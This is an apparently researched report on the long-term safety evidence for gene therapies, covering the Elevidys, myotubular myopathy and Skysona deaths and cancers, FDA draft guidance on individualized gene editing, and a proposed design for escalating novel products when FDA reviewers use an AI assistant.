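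Gene editing changes DNA the patient already has. In CRISPR systems, a short molecule called a guide RNA leads an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA. Some enzymes cut both strands there, while base editors change a single letter without cutting both. The enzyme can also act on similar sequences elsewhere, which RAPS calls off-target editing. All of these edits, including the unwanted ones, are permanent, even though the enzyme soon disappears.

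| Method | What stays in the cell | Main long-term concern | Follow-up the FDA recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV vector | Mostly separate rings of DNA | Lasting organ damage, loss of effect | Up to 5 years |
| Integrating vector | A new gene in the chromosomes | Blood cancer | 15 years |
| Gene editing | Changed letters in the patient's DNA | Edits at the wrong place | 15 years |

### Why the data are so thin

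If a patient develops liver injury while taking a tablet, the doctor can stop the tablet and see whether the liver recovers. This protects the patient and helps show whether the tablet caused the injury. Doctors cannot withdraw an AAV vector after infusing it, and antibodies against its shell usually rule out a second dose, so each patient provides one observation.

There are also few patients. Most cell and gene therapies have long-term effects that short trials with few participants cannot easily measure, according to *FDA Touts Continued Commitment To Cell And Gene Therapy Products* (2025), a summary of FDA drafts by the law firm Sheppard Mullin. If none of *n* patients suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, or 5% for a trial with 60 patients.

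Elevidys, a treatment for a muscle disease, shows how easily a trial can miss a rare harm. Its maker, Sarepta, says more than 1,200 patients have received it. Two of them died of liver failure, about 1 in 600. One of the company's trials enrolled 55 participants. If all patients faced the average risk, there would be a 91% chance of no such deaths in a trial of that size.

The FDA's answer is to collect more data after approval. Akin's *FDA Presses Forward On PDUFA VII CGT Commitments* (2025) lists health records, insurance claims and patient registries among the sources the agency suggests, partly to look for cancers that appear later. Under this approach, some patients will receive the product before anyone knows how large the risk is.

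### Four deaths in an earlier trial

The most useful warning about Elevidys came from a trial for another disease, X-linked myotubular myopathy. Boys with this disease have very weak muscles from birth, and most need a ventilator. Audentes, later bought by Astellas, began treating them in 2017 with an AAV8 vector at two doses, 1.3 × 10¹⁴ and 3.5 × 10¹⁴ vector particles per kilogram. Some boys became strong enough to come off the ventilator.

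In 2020 three of the 17 boys on the higher dose died after developing severe liver disease. The three were older and heavier than most of the others and had signs of existing liver or bile-duct disease. The FDA halted the trial and later let it resume at the lower dose, which earlier participants had survived. In September 2021 a boy who had received the lower dose also died, after his liver tests became abnormal.

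There had also been a warning from animal research. In 2018 a team led by James Wilson at the University of Pennsylvania reported giving three monkeys a related vector at 2 × 10¹⁴ particles per kilogram of body weight. All three had raised liver enzymes, and one developed liver failure. A simple rule that compared each planned dose with those results would have flagged the higher dose in the myotubular myopathy trial. It would not have identified which of the 17 boys given that dose were in danger, and 14 of them survived.

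After the first three deaths, a rule based on dose alone would have wrongly passed the fourth boy's treatment, because the lower dose was within earlier experience. Researchers have since paid more attention to liver problems caused by the disease itself. An expert who knew about these problems in 2020 could have questioned whether lowering the dose was enough.

### Elevidys: the approval and the expansion

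Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease in which the body cannot make working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. Most boys with it lose the ability to walk around the age of 12, and many die in their twenties or thirties. The dystrophin gene is too large for an AAV vector, so Elevidys carries instructions for a miniature version of the protein. It uses the AAVrh74 shell, and its dose of 1.33 × 10¹⁴ particles per kilogram is almost the same as the lower dose in the myotubular myopathy trial.

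In 2023 three FDA review teams recommended against approving Elevidys. Citeline's *Sarepta’s Elevidys* reports that they considered exploratory analyses of four- and five-year-olds insufficient. BioPharma Dive reported that Peter Marks, then head of CBER, overruled them. Marks's *Center Director Decisional Memo* states that he had read the reviews and recommendations of staff from several offices. He granted accelerated approval, which allows a product to be sold on the basis of an early measure reasonably likely to predict benefit. For Elevidys, that measure was the amount of miniature dystrophin in muscle. The approval covered only four- and five-year-olds who could walk.

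A larger trial, EMBARK, then failed on its main measure of movement. When Sarepta applied to expand the approval, three review teams and two senior officials recommended rejection because the data were insufficient and conflicting, according to BioPharma Dive. Marks wrote, "I come to a different conclusion regarding the overall interpretation of the data." Citeline's *Déjà Vu* describes his reasoning as an appeal to the totality of the evidence. An FDA memo on the application cites results at 52 weeks for standing up, walking or running ten metres, and climbing stairs, all with *p*-values below 0.01.

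According to Public Citizen, a consumer group critical of the decision, the FDA gave full approval on 20 June 2024 for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. EMBARK had enrolled only patients who could walk. For those who could not, the agency relied partly on levels of miniature dystrophin and on small groups in another trial.

The reviewers' main objection was about benefit, so they shouldn't be credited with predicting the deaths. Their doubts still mattered for safety, because a small risk of death is harder to justify when the benefit is uncertain. The liver risk was already known, since the first label warned of serious liver injury and the four deaths in the other trial were public.

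### The deaths and the response

In March 2025 a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy died of liver failure after receiving Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys, and a second died in June. Neither boy could walk, and both had sharply raised liver enzymes, according to AABB's *FDA Adds Boxed Warning for Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy* (2025). After the second death, Sarepta's chief executive told investors that "liver injury is a known risk of AAV therapies", as BioSpace's *Sarepta’s DMD Gene Therapy Staves Off Disease Three Years After Treatment* reports.

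Accounts differ on who stopped the shipments. MedNous' *FDA updates warning for gene therapy* describes a voluntary pause by Sarepta for patients who could not walk, while BioSpace attributes the pause to the FDA. Shipments stopped in two steps. Sarepta stopped supplying these patients in June. In July the FDA asked it to stop all shipments, after news that an adult with another muscle disease had died following treatment with a different Sarepta therapy. Both therapies used the AAVrh74 shell, according to Pharmacally. Sarepta first refused to stop supplying patients who could walk, then agreed, and a week later the FDA allowed those shipments to resume.

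That July Sarepta also accepted the FDA's request for a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US label, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *FDA Approves New Safety Warning and Revised Indication for ELEVIDYS* (2025). The FDA approved the new label in November and limited Elevidys to patients aged four and over who can walk. It also required Sarepta to observe 200 patients for at least 12 months, with liver tests at fixed intervals.

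At a risk of 1 in 600, a study of 200 patients has only a 28% chance of including a fatal liver failure. It can measure milder liver injury much better, because that is more common. If it enrols only patients the label now covers, it will reveal little about those who cannot walk. Sarepta is testing in about 25 of those patients whether sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, reduces liver injury. Sarepta (2026) expects 12-week results in the first quarter of 2027. Even if none of the 25 suffers liver failure, the true rate could be as high as 11%.

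Sarepta's later data on benefit are more favourable. Over three years, the time EMBARK patients took to stand up worsened 73% more slowly than in an outside comparison group. Sarepta (2026) also reports lasting benefits in patients treated at ages 8 to 12 and no new safety signals. These are company analyses with outside comparison groups, which may differ from the treated patients in ways that matching does not remove. They also concern patients who could walk, so they do not settle whether the 2024 expansion was justified for patients who could not.

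### Vector, dose or patients?

No single feature explains both sets of deaths. The two therapies used different shells, and most patients who received either one survived. The dose per kilogram was the same for Elevidys patients who could walk and those who could not. In the myotubular myopathy trial, a patient died even at the lower dose. Existing liver disease may explain much of what happened in that trial, but it has not been shown to explain the Elevidys deaths.

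Weight could matter in both cases. At the Elevidys dose, a 20 kg boy receives about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ particles and a 50 kg boy about 6.7 × 10¹⁵. The liver grows proportionally less than the rest of the body, so each gram of liver may receive more of the vector in a heavier boy. A record that gives only the dose per kilogram does not show this difference.

The most plausible explanation is that a high dose became more dangerous in certain patients, but the evidence is thin. If all Elevidys patients had faced equal risk, the chance of both deaths occurring among those unable to walk would be 25% if that group made up half of all patients, and about 3% if it made up a sixth.

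| Decision | Facts already available | What a flag could have pointed out |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the higher dose for myotubular myopathy | From 2018, liver failure in a monkey at a lower dose | The dose exceeds one that was toxic in animals |
| Return to the lower dose | Three deaths in boys with signs of liver disease | The new patients have the same underlying disease |
| Elevidys for ages 4 and 5 | Four deaths with another shell | A similar dose has been followed by a death |
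| Elevidys for patients who cannot walk | EMBARK included no such patients | The main trial does not cover this group |
| Continued supply after March 2025 | One fatal liver failure | The death occurred in the group with the least data |

A flag that checked each feature separately would have missed the problem with the 2024 expansion, because the shell, the dose per kilogram and the disease all had precedents in the approved product. Checking combinations of features would catch the new patient group, but it would also flag nearly every other case. If experts describe each case by five features with four possible values each, there are 1,024 combinations, and 30 earlier products used in one patient group each can cover at most 3% of them. A flag that goes off for almost every case doesn't help a reviewer prioritize, so someone has to decide which differences matter biologically.

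A document search might also have missed the best precedent. A reviewer who asked about liver risks in Duchenne would probably receive papers on Duchenne. The relevant deaths involved a different disease, viral shell and company, but those patients, like patients given Elevidys, had received a high dose of an AAV vector into a vein.

Better detection would not have been enough. In 2024 the reviewers knew the data were weak, and their objections reached the most senior official in CBER, who weighed them differently. He would have learned nothing new from a flag that the main trial had no patients in wheelchairs. The flag might have helped only if it had triggered a further step, such as closer liver monitoring for the first patients in that group.

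### Blood cancers years after Skysona

The harm from Skysona took much longer to appear. Skysona treats cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the protective coating of nerves in the brains of young boys. The company bluebird bio developed it using a lentiviral vector, an integrating vector made from HIV altered so that it cannot multiply. Three of 67 trial participants had developed a blood cancer by the time the FDA granted accelerated approval in September 2022, and the label carried a boxed warning from the start.

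By 2024 the number had risen to seven, as the trials' investigators reported in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. In August 2025 the FDA put it at 10 of 67, or 15%, and then limited Skysona to boys without a suitable matched stem cell donor. Doctors had treated no new trial participants, so the known risk more than tripled only because time had passed.

The first seven diagnoses came 14, 26, 28, 36, 42, 57 and 92 months after treatment. Two years of follow-up would have found one of the seven cancers, and five years would have found six. A monitoring system that counted the low number of cases in the first two years as proof of safety would have relaxed its checks just before most of the cases appeared.

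Six of the seven were among the 35 boys in the second trial, and one was among the 32 in the first. The trials used different chemotherapy and different methods of collecting stem cells. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance, but a flag should still cover the whole procedure, because the two groups would look identical if only the vector and the gene were compared.

As with Elevidys, the type of harm was familiar. In trials in the early 2000s, an older kind of integrating vector had caused leukaemia in children with an immune disorder. Developers expected lentiviral vectors to be safer, but nobody could estimate the remaining risk without waiting.

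The FDA therefore recommends following recipients of integrating vectors for 15 years, with an examination at least once a year for the first five years and contact at least once a year after that. For Skysona, it required a 15-year study. Keeping track of people for so long is difficult. If 5% of the remaining participants dropped out each year, only 46% would remain at the end. The FDA's *Human Gene Therapy Products Incorporating Human Genome Editing* also has a section on long-term follow-up, because a harmful edit could take as long to cause a cancer as a badly placed vector could.

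### A treatment for one infant

Gene editing has since produced a therapy with no earlier patients. KJ Muldoon was born with CPS1 deficiency, in which the liver cannot process the waste from protein, so ammonia builds up in the blood and can cause brain damage or death. Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and the University of Pennsylvania designed a base editor to correct his mutation, and he received the first infusion in February 2025.

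His doctors could not compare him with other recipients, so they relied on knowledge of the disease and tests of the editor. In mice, the treatment edited 42% of liver cells, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA illuminates new approval pathway for bespoke gene editing therapies*. Fat particles, rather than an AAV vector, carried the editor, which made repeated dosing possible. The doctors started with a low dose and gave two larger ones after seeing how he responded.

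BioSpace's *Gene therapy leaders aim to help more Baby KJs* quotes a Johns Hopkins University researcher who wrote in 2026 that KJ was "thriving". That is encouraging, but one child's recovery cannot show how often the treatment would help or harm other patients. His doctors also did not take a liver sample, so nobody knows what share of his liver cells the treatment edited.

### The "plausible mechanism" approach

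Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, then the heads of the FDA and CBER, used KJ's case in November 2025 to propose a route to approval for similar treatments. The draft guidance followed in February 2026. FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) lists five elements:

- a specific abnormality with a clear link to the disease;
- a therapy that targets this abnormality or a closely related process;
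- good knowledge of how the disease develops without treatment;
- confirmation that the therapy reached or edited its target;
- an improvement in patients' health or in the course of the disease.

The approach is for diseases with too few patients for a randomised trial. The first study in people may also provide the main evidence for approval, by comparing each patient with their own earlier condition and with records of untreated patients. The FDA accepts that safety data will be limited and may require more after approval. It asks for results strong enough to rule out chance, but does not specify a number of patients.

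Part of the draft works like an applicability domain. For antisense drugs, which are short strands that act on RNA, the FDA allows fewer safety studies if the drug belongs to a well-characterised chemical class. A drug outside such a class may need a more traditional programme. The FDA links unfamiliar chemistry to a specific consequence, much as M7 does for impurities.

### When is a new therapy similar enough?

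Many genetic diseases can be caused by any of hundreds of mutations in one gene. According to BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy*, Marks argued in 2024 that the FDA could not review each editing product from the beginning, because products that target the liver might be "99.9% identical". In June 2026 the agency published a draft on reusing earlier data, *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in the Development of Human Gene Therapy Products*. Under the draft, sponsors may draw on manufacturing data, laboratory and animal studies, and clinical results, but they should always give a scientific reason why the data apply to the new product (FDA, 2026).

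The draft of 27 October 2026 goes further and would let one application cover a family of editing products that treat a disease caused by a single gene and are meant to produce the same editing outcome. The sponsor would define an "individualized feature space", meaning the limits within which the editing components may vary, and set laboratory criteria for safety and activity. After approval, the sponsor could usually add a product within those limits without another clinical trial, according to Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development, Issues Draft Guidance* (2026). The FDA expects clinical data for a new product if the link between its laboratory and clinical results is not well understood or predictable.

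| Evidence | Can it carry over to a new member of the family? |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing methods and delivery particle | Yes, if the sponsor justifies it |
| Clinical safety and effectiveness | Yes, if laboratory results predict them well |
| Editing at the intended place | No, the sponsor tests each product |
| Edits at other places | No, the sponsor tests each product |

The last two rows show why "99.9% identical" is a poor measure of risk. Suppose two products use the same fat particle and the same editor, whose RNA is 5,000 letters long. Their guide RNAs are each 100 letters long and differ only in the 20 letters that recognise the target. The products share 99.6% of their RNA sequence, but those 20 letters determine where the enzyme goes.

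In a random sequence as long as the human genome, about 11 places would differ from a given 20-letter guide by at most three letters and have the neighbouring letters that a common CRISPR enzyme needs. A different guide would have a different set of places. Real genomes are not random and most such places are harmless, but finding no problem with one guide does not show that another is safe.

An image detector has the same problem when its features do not capture the difference between cats and dogs. A similarity score is useful only if it gives weight to the properties that affect the outcome. Scientists know that the guide matters for off-target edits, but they may not know which property to measure for a rare immune reaction or liver injury.

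Choosing a cell for the test requires a similar judgement. For editing inside the body, the FDA recommends using cells that represent the target tissue. If these are unavailable or hard to use, sponsors may consider other cells or methods. RAPS reports that the industry group BIO and the drug company Lilly asked for more information on off-target data for such products. A test that finds no off-target edits in a substitute cell is reassuring only if the editor can reach the same stretches of DNA in that cell as in the patient's liver.

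The proposed limits also concern the editing components, but the record of Elevidys suggests that the patients can be what is unfamiliar. Suppose a sponsor develops a family of editing therapies for Wilson disease, in which copper damages the liver, and tests the first products in patients with mild damage. A new guide for another mutation passes every laboratory test, but its first recipient has advanced liver scarring. Cells in a dish cannot show how that liver will respond to the particles. The sponsor would need a separate rule on patients, perhaps in the label.

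The number of earlier products matters too. If laboratory tests correctly predicted the clinical result for all of the first eight, the tests' true failure rate could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. That limit applies to the ninth product only if it is exchangeable with the first eight.

### Arguments for and against the FDA's approach

Supporters of sharing evidence between therapies point first to patients for whom no ordinary trial will ever be possible. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that a disease with 100 mutations in the same gene would no longer need 100 clinical trials, Fierce Biotech reported. For a dying infant, waiting for more evidence can be riskier than treating without it. Sharing evidence may also make treatments affordable to develop, and it lets developers use existing safety data instead of repeating studies in animals and people.

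Companies are already developing products that might qualify. Beam Therapeutics has a trial covering several mutations that cause phenylketonuria, a disorder of protein metabolism. Prime Medicine's treatment for Wilson disease targets one mutation, and analysts quoted by BioSpace expect later versions for other mutations to rely mainly on laboratory evidence.

Some critics think the FDA has not gone far enough. Kiran Musunuru, who helped treat KJ, called the 2025 article "light on specifics", according to Fierce Biotech's *Prasad, Makary unveil new FDA path for accelerating custom gene editing therapies*. After the February draft, The Scientist reported that researchers wanted clearer rules on manufacturing and data sharing. EveryONE Medicines, which developed individualized treatments, announced in March 2026 that it would close. An anonymous source blamed the requirement to file a separate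 application for each drug. The October draft addresses that complaint for some editing products, but a company must get a first product approved before it can add others.

The opposite worry is that approval will come before anyone can see the harm. An unnamed FDA official told reporters that the agency may withdraw a product if later studies show it to be less safe or effective than expected. Withdrawal protects future patients but cannot reverse the edit in patients already treated. If a family of products shares a particle and an editor, a delayed harm from either could affect patients with any mutation the family covers.

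The approach also depends on having enough experts to judge whether a sponsor's reasons for reusing data are sound. By the end of September 2026, CBER's total workforce had shrunk by 36 people, according to BioSpace. The comment period for the October draft closed on 27 November, and the FDA has not yet decided how much evidence is enough to show that a laboratory result predicts what happens in a patient.

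## Designing the escalation of a novel gene therapy

An escalation rule for a novel gene therapy has to work even when the AI tool gives a confident answer and the reviewer has noticed nothing unusual. The design below is this report's proposal. No regulator has adopted it and nobody has tested it as a whole, although each part addresses a weakness that researchers or regulators have documented. It is meant for an FDA reviewer who reads applications with an AI assistant like Elsa.

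### An invented product and what makes it new

Suppose a sponsor files an IND for Kelorin, an invented AAV product for an inherited kidney disease. It has the same protein shell as an approved product that doctors infuse into a vein. Doctors would infuse Kelorin into the artery that supplies the kidney, a route nobody has used with this shell. The highest earlier dose was 1 × 10¹⁴ particles per kilogram, in children who weighed up to 20 kg. The sponsor plans 2 × 10¹⁴ particles per kilogram for patients who weigh up to 60 kg. The dose per kilogram doubles, but the largest total dose rises sixfold, from 2 × 10¹⁵ to 1.2 × 10¹⁶ particles.

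A detector would rate much of the application as familiar. The shell has years of safety data, and a search would return many documents about it, including the approved product's label.

### Triggers that do not depend on the model

The design starts with a short list of yes-or-no questions about the product. The sponsor answers them on a form and the reviewer confirms the answers, so no language model is involved. A single "yes" sends the product to a specialist.

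| Trigger | Kelorin | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| New vector or delivery particle | No | A similarity score can miss the property that matters |
| New route for this vector | Yes | The route affects which organs receive most of the vector |
| Dose above earlier human experience, per kilogram or in total, or at a level toxic in animals | Yes | Monkeys had liver injury before boys died in the myotubular myopathy trial |
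| New edit, meaning a new guide or editor | No, it adds a gene | The guide determines where the enzyme acts |
| Patients unlike those in earlier trials | Yes | The Elevidys deaths occurred in a group its main trial had excluded |
| No approved product with a similar vector, route and dose | Yes | There is no close precedent to check an answer against |

Almost every new gene therapy would meet at least one of these conditions. If every document about Kelorin went to a specialist, the list would be useless. The specialist reviews the product once, at the start, and writes down which subjects its new features affect. For Kelorin these might be liver and kidney safety, immune reactions, and the dose for the first patients. Later questions on those subjects go to the specialist, while questions about how the shell is made can follow the normal route.

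In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a consultant describes a case that shows why such a rule is useful. A European drug company had built an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from the normal manufacturing process. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. When the tool did not find words such as "sterile", it rated the deviation low or medium, although some should have been rated high. Quality staff approved every rating because each looked plausible. The consultant and the company found the pattern only when they compared several months of results by site.

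The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site not in its training data. This rule applies however confident the tool is and whether or not a reviewer suspects a problem. The account is one consultant's anecdote and includes no error rates, but the mechanism is easy to follow.

A list of triggers can catch only the kinds of novelty that experts thought of. If Kelorin's sponsor changed a purification step and left more empty shells in each dose, none of the six questions would reveal the change. The experts who maintain the list would have to revise it whenever a harm arose that no trigger covered.

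### Signals from the model can only add cases

Model-based signals are a second layer, meant to catch novelty that the list misses. They may send a case to the specialist but may never cancel a trigger, because a score that marks Kelorin's text as ordinary gives no information about the kidney artery.

For an assistant that retrieves documents, the simplest signal is a comparison of each cited source's tags with the therapy under review. Staff tag each stored document with the vector, route, dose range and patient group it covers. If the assistant cites the approved product's label when reviewing Kelorin, the software shows the reviewer that the label covers intravenous infusion at half Kelorin's dose per kilogram. This check does not require an estimate of the model's uncertainty, but it depends on correct tags.

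Other signals could be low similarity between the question and every stored passage, disagreement between repeated answers, or a large drop in semantic entropy once the model receives the older product's guidance. The evidence for all of these is weaker.

### The absence of a warning counts as no information

The third part is a default status of "not assessed" for every answer about a product that met a trigger. A reviewer can change the status to "covered" only by naming evidence that applies to the product's vector, route, dose and patients. A lack of warning from the assistant does not change the status. Practice under ICH M7 has a similar effect on out-of-domain impurities.

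The FDA's warning letter of April 2026 went to a company without such a default, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan that had used AI to write its manufacturing documents. According to FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the owner told inspectors that she had not known about process validation because her AI agent never told her it was required. (Process validation shows that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should.)

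The letter treats the failure to review the AI's documents as a violation. If the company resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. But the company also had much larger problems. Inspectors found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The case is therefore weak evidence about how well-run manufacturers use AI.

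It was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). Michael Davis, then acting director of CDER, later said that the person who clears the output must be an expert. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) points out that neither statement explains how much review is enough. If staff must check every output equally closely, a reliable tool saves them little time. Labeling each answer with a status would let them check the "not assessed" ones most closely.

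### The "undecided" result in Europe's draft Annex 22

European regulators have drafted a rule under which a model could withhold a result. PIC/S's *Annex 22* would add a chapter on AI to the European Union's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). PIC/S is an international association of authorities that inspect drug manufacturers. Under the draft, models should have a threshold so that they make predictions "only when suitable". If the confidence score is very low, "it should be considered whether the model should flag the outcome as ‘undecided’".

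That wording requires a manufacturer to consider the flag but not to use it. The draft does not define "very low" or specify who must handle an undecided result. The flag would also miss a confident error, such as the low ratings at the packaging site. Other clauses are more helpful for unfamiliar cases. A process expert must take responsibility for a description of all common and rare variations in the model's input. The manufacturer must then monitor whether new inputs still fit that description and test each relevant subgroup on enough data.

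The draft covers critical uses in manufacturing, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, so it would not apply to an agency's own review of Kelorin. It allows only models that do not learn during use and always return the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". They may help with non-critical work if qualified staff make sure the output is suitable.

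In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) explains why an "undecided" flag fits language models poorly. A classifier calibrated on a defined set of cases can have a meaningful confidence score, but a language model's next-word probability does not estimate whether a statement is true. The flag works only if the model can detect gaps in its knowledge. In the medical tests, GPT-4.1 never abstained, even when the key fact was missing, which supports his point.

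The final version of Annex 22 may drop the exclusion. The public consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, and EMA reports that it suggested support for allowing generative AI in manufacturing. The agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to collect expert evidence and was still considering the results. According to Drapeau, inspectors planned to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027 as the publication date. Pharmaceutical Online noted that Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November.

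### Who receives the case and what they write down

The fourth part names the recipient. For Kelorin, the procedure would name one specialist in AAV safety and one deputy, and reserve working hours for both. An instruction like "Consult an expert if needed" would leave a busy reviewer to decide whether to call someone, and whom. The specialist needs the authority to ask the sponsor for data and to require precautions in the trial. The reserved hours may be the hardest part to provide, because the FDA is still rebuilding its gene therapy staff.

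The reviewers' objections to Elevidys reached the head of CBER, who overruled them, so the design does not rely on authority alone. If the specialist confirms that Kelorin is novel in a way that could affect safety, the design requires at least one precaution unless someone with the authority to waive it does so in writing. One suitable precaution would be to treat the first patients one at a time, several weeks apart, with frequent liver tests. Doctors usually cannot adjust the dose of an AAV vector within one patient, but spacing the patients lets them learn from each one before they treat the next.

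Every override needs a recorded reason that a colleague can check, whether a reviewer is dismissing a flag or a manager is rejecting the specialist's advice. "Not relevant" is not enough, because nobody can check it. An acceptable reason would be "The sponsor's monkey study used the same artery and 2.5 times the dose, and liver enzymes stayed normal," which a colleague can check by opening the study.

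These records also help the agency maintain the system. If reviewers dismiss 95% of the flags from one trigger and later events prove the dismissals right, the trigger is probably too broad. If reviewers dismiss every flag with the same sentence, they may have stopped reading the flags. The records take time to write, and a hurried reviewer may give a reason that sounds better than the real one, so a supervisor should compare a sample of the records with the evidence they cite.

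### How many cases the specialist would get

Suppose reviewers give the assistant 1,000 items in a month, such as questions or documents to summarise, and 20 of them involve something novel. A detector that catches 90% of novel items and wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones flags 18 of the 20 novel items and 98 of the 980 familiar ones. The specialist receives 116 items, about one in six of them novel, and 2 novel items are missed.

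If a full review takes an hour and the specialist has 25 hours a week, the 116 items take more than four and a half weeks. The agency can raise the detector's threshold so that it flags fewer items. If the detector then catches 75% of novel items at a false alarm rate of 2%, it sends the specialist 35 items, 15 of them novel, and misses 5 novel items.

The agency can also use both thresholds. Items above the stricter one get a full review, and the 81 items between the two get a ten-minute check. Three of those 81 are novel. In the table, the short check is assumed to catch two of them, which then get a full review.

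| Set-up | Full reviews | Ten-minute checks | Novel items missed | Specialist hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold only | 116 | 0 | 2 | 116 |
| Stricter threshold only | 35 | 0 | 5 | 35 |
| Both thresholds | 37 | 81 | 3 | 51 |
| Rule-based triggers, then the stricter threshold | 62 | 0 | 1 | 62 |

In the last row, the rule-based triggers send 40 items to the specialist, including 16 of the 20 novel ones. The detector then screens the other 960 items at the stricter threshold, finds 3 of the 4 remaining novel items and wrongly flags 19 familiar ones. Finding 3 of the 4 may be too optimistic, because the items the triggers miss are probably harder to recognise than average. If the detector finds none of them, the agency misses all 4 and the specialist spends 59 hours.

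The detection rates are assumptions, and 90% at a 10% false alarm rate is optimistic for novel products that resemble earlier ones. In image tests by Li and colleagues, confidence-based methods missed more than 60% of novel cases of this kind at a 5% false alarm rate. With a 60% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate, the detector would send the specialist 57 items, only 8 of them novel, and would miss the other 12 novel items. The share of correct flags also depends on how common novel items are. If 5 of the 1,000 items were novel instead of 20, the first detector would still raise about 104 flags, but only 4 or 5 would be correct.

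Before an agency can choose a threshold, it has to decide how many specialist hours it will commit to avoid missing one case. Moving from the stricter threshold to the lower one finds 3 more novel items but takes 81 more hours, or 27 hours per item. Those 81 hours are a small commitment if one of the items would have led to a fatal dose, but a large one if all three concern the wording of a label.

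### What people do with deferred cases and wrong advice

Research on medical images offers some evidence that software can decide when to hand a case to a person. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2023) describes a system called CoDoC, which learns from past cases that include the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It finds the scores at which clinicians were right more often than the AI, then defers new cases with those scores to clinicians. On historical UK breast screening data, CoDoC cut false positives by 25% at the same rate of missed cancers and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%.

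CoDoC can find scores at which the AI is confident and usually wrong, which a simple threshold cannot do. But it needs many past cases with known outcomes, and it relies on new cases resembling them. Screening programmes have thousands of mammograms, but no earlier product shares Kelorin's route and dose. The CoDoC result therefore supports learned deferral for routine tasks, such as sorting common adverse event reports, and fixed triggers for products like Kelorin.

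Later systems extend the idea to language models. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, proposed one that sends unclear cases to a clinician along with the model's guidance. The guidance could save time, but it could also influence the clinician, who is supposed to judge the case independently.

A randomised trial suggests that this risk is real. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six case descriptions with advice from ChatGPT-4o to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each had 20 hours of training in the use of AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. If the errors did not affect their scores on the other three cases, they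 averaged only about 62% on the altered ones.

An explanation next to the advice may not prevent this. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 US hospital clinicians using an image-reading model rather than a language model. Systematically biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points, and images highlighting what had influenced the model did not significantly reduce that drop.

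Both studies used short written cases, whereas a drug reviewer has more time and can ask colleagues. The reviewer may also face a harder task, since an answer about Kelorin can be wrong even when its citation is correct. The design therefore has the specialist record a first judgement before seeing the assistant's answer. If the two differ, a second person looks at the evidence. This takes some time but applies only to escalated items.

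Training should also be specific enough to test. Drapeau lists skills that a company can measure, such as detecting an invented reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. He argues that a person qualifies only for a particular system, version and task. For Kelorin, it would also be useful to test whether the reviewer notices when an accurate citation concerns a different route of administration.

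### Testing again after every change

The sixth part of the design is to test the tool again after any change to the language model, the embedding model, the standing instructions or the way documents are stored, because a threshold set for the old version may not suit the new one. Annex 22 would require manufacturers to document every change to a model or its surrounding process, but would let them skip a new test if they justified that decision. This design makes the new test mandatory for a tool that handles novel gene therapies.

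An agency that rents a model may not know when it changes. Drapeau notes that a supplier can alter the model, its instructions or its safety filters on its own schedule. The contract should therefore fix a version and require notice of changes. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) proposes running a fixed test every night to catch unannounced changes. Innolitics sells such services, but the test costs little to run. With 40 novel items in the nightly set, a fall in detection from 90% to 70% would mean 28 flags instead of 36, which staff would notice. A fall to 85% would mean only two fewer flags, which could be chance.

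### Test methods from the FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA's device center published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that describes possible test methods. It is not draft guidance and proposes no change in policy. Comments closed on 19 October. The paper covers devices for patients and clinicians, so it does not apply to Elsa or a company's drafting tool, but several of its tests would suit the escalation of Kelorin.

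According to Innolitics, the paper lists ten elements that a test could cover. One is whether the device detects and escalates dangerous situations, and the test checks for both too many escalations and too few. Another is whether the device stays within its intended scope, though refusing too often also counts as a failure. A third treats false confidence about disputed or outdated information as a safety failure. Others cover repeated and reworded questions and, for agents, whether a person must approve irreversible steps.

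These tests apply to the device as users will receive it, including its instructions, document search and interface, not just the underlying model. The law firm WSGR adds that it may be right to measure the person and AI as a team. For Kelorin, the main result would then be how often reviewers send the right questions to the specialist. The number of warnings from the assistant would only partly explain that result.

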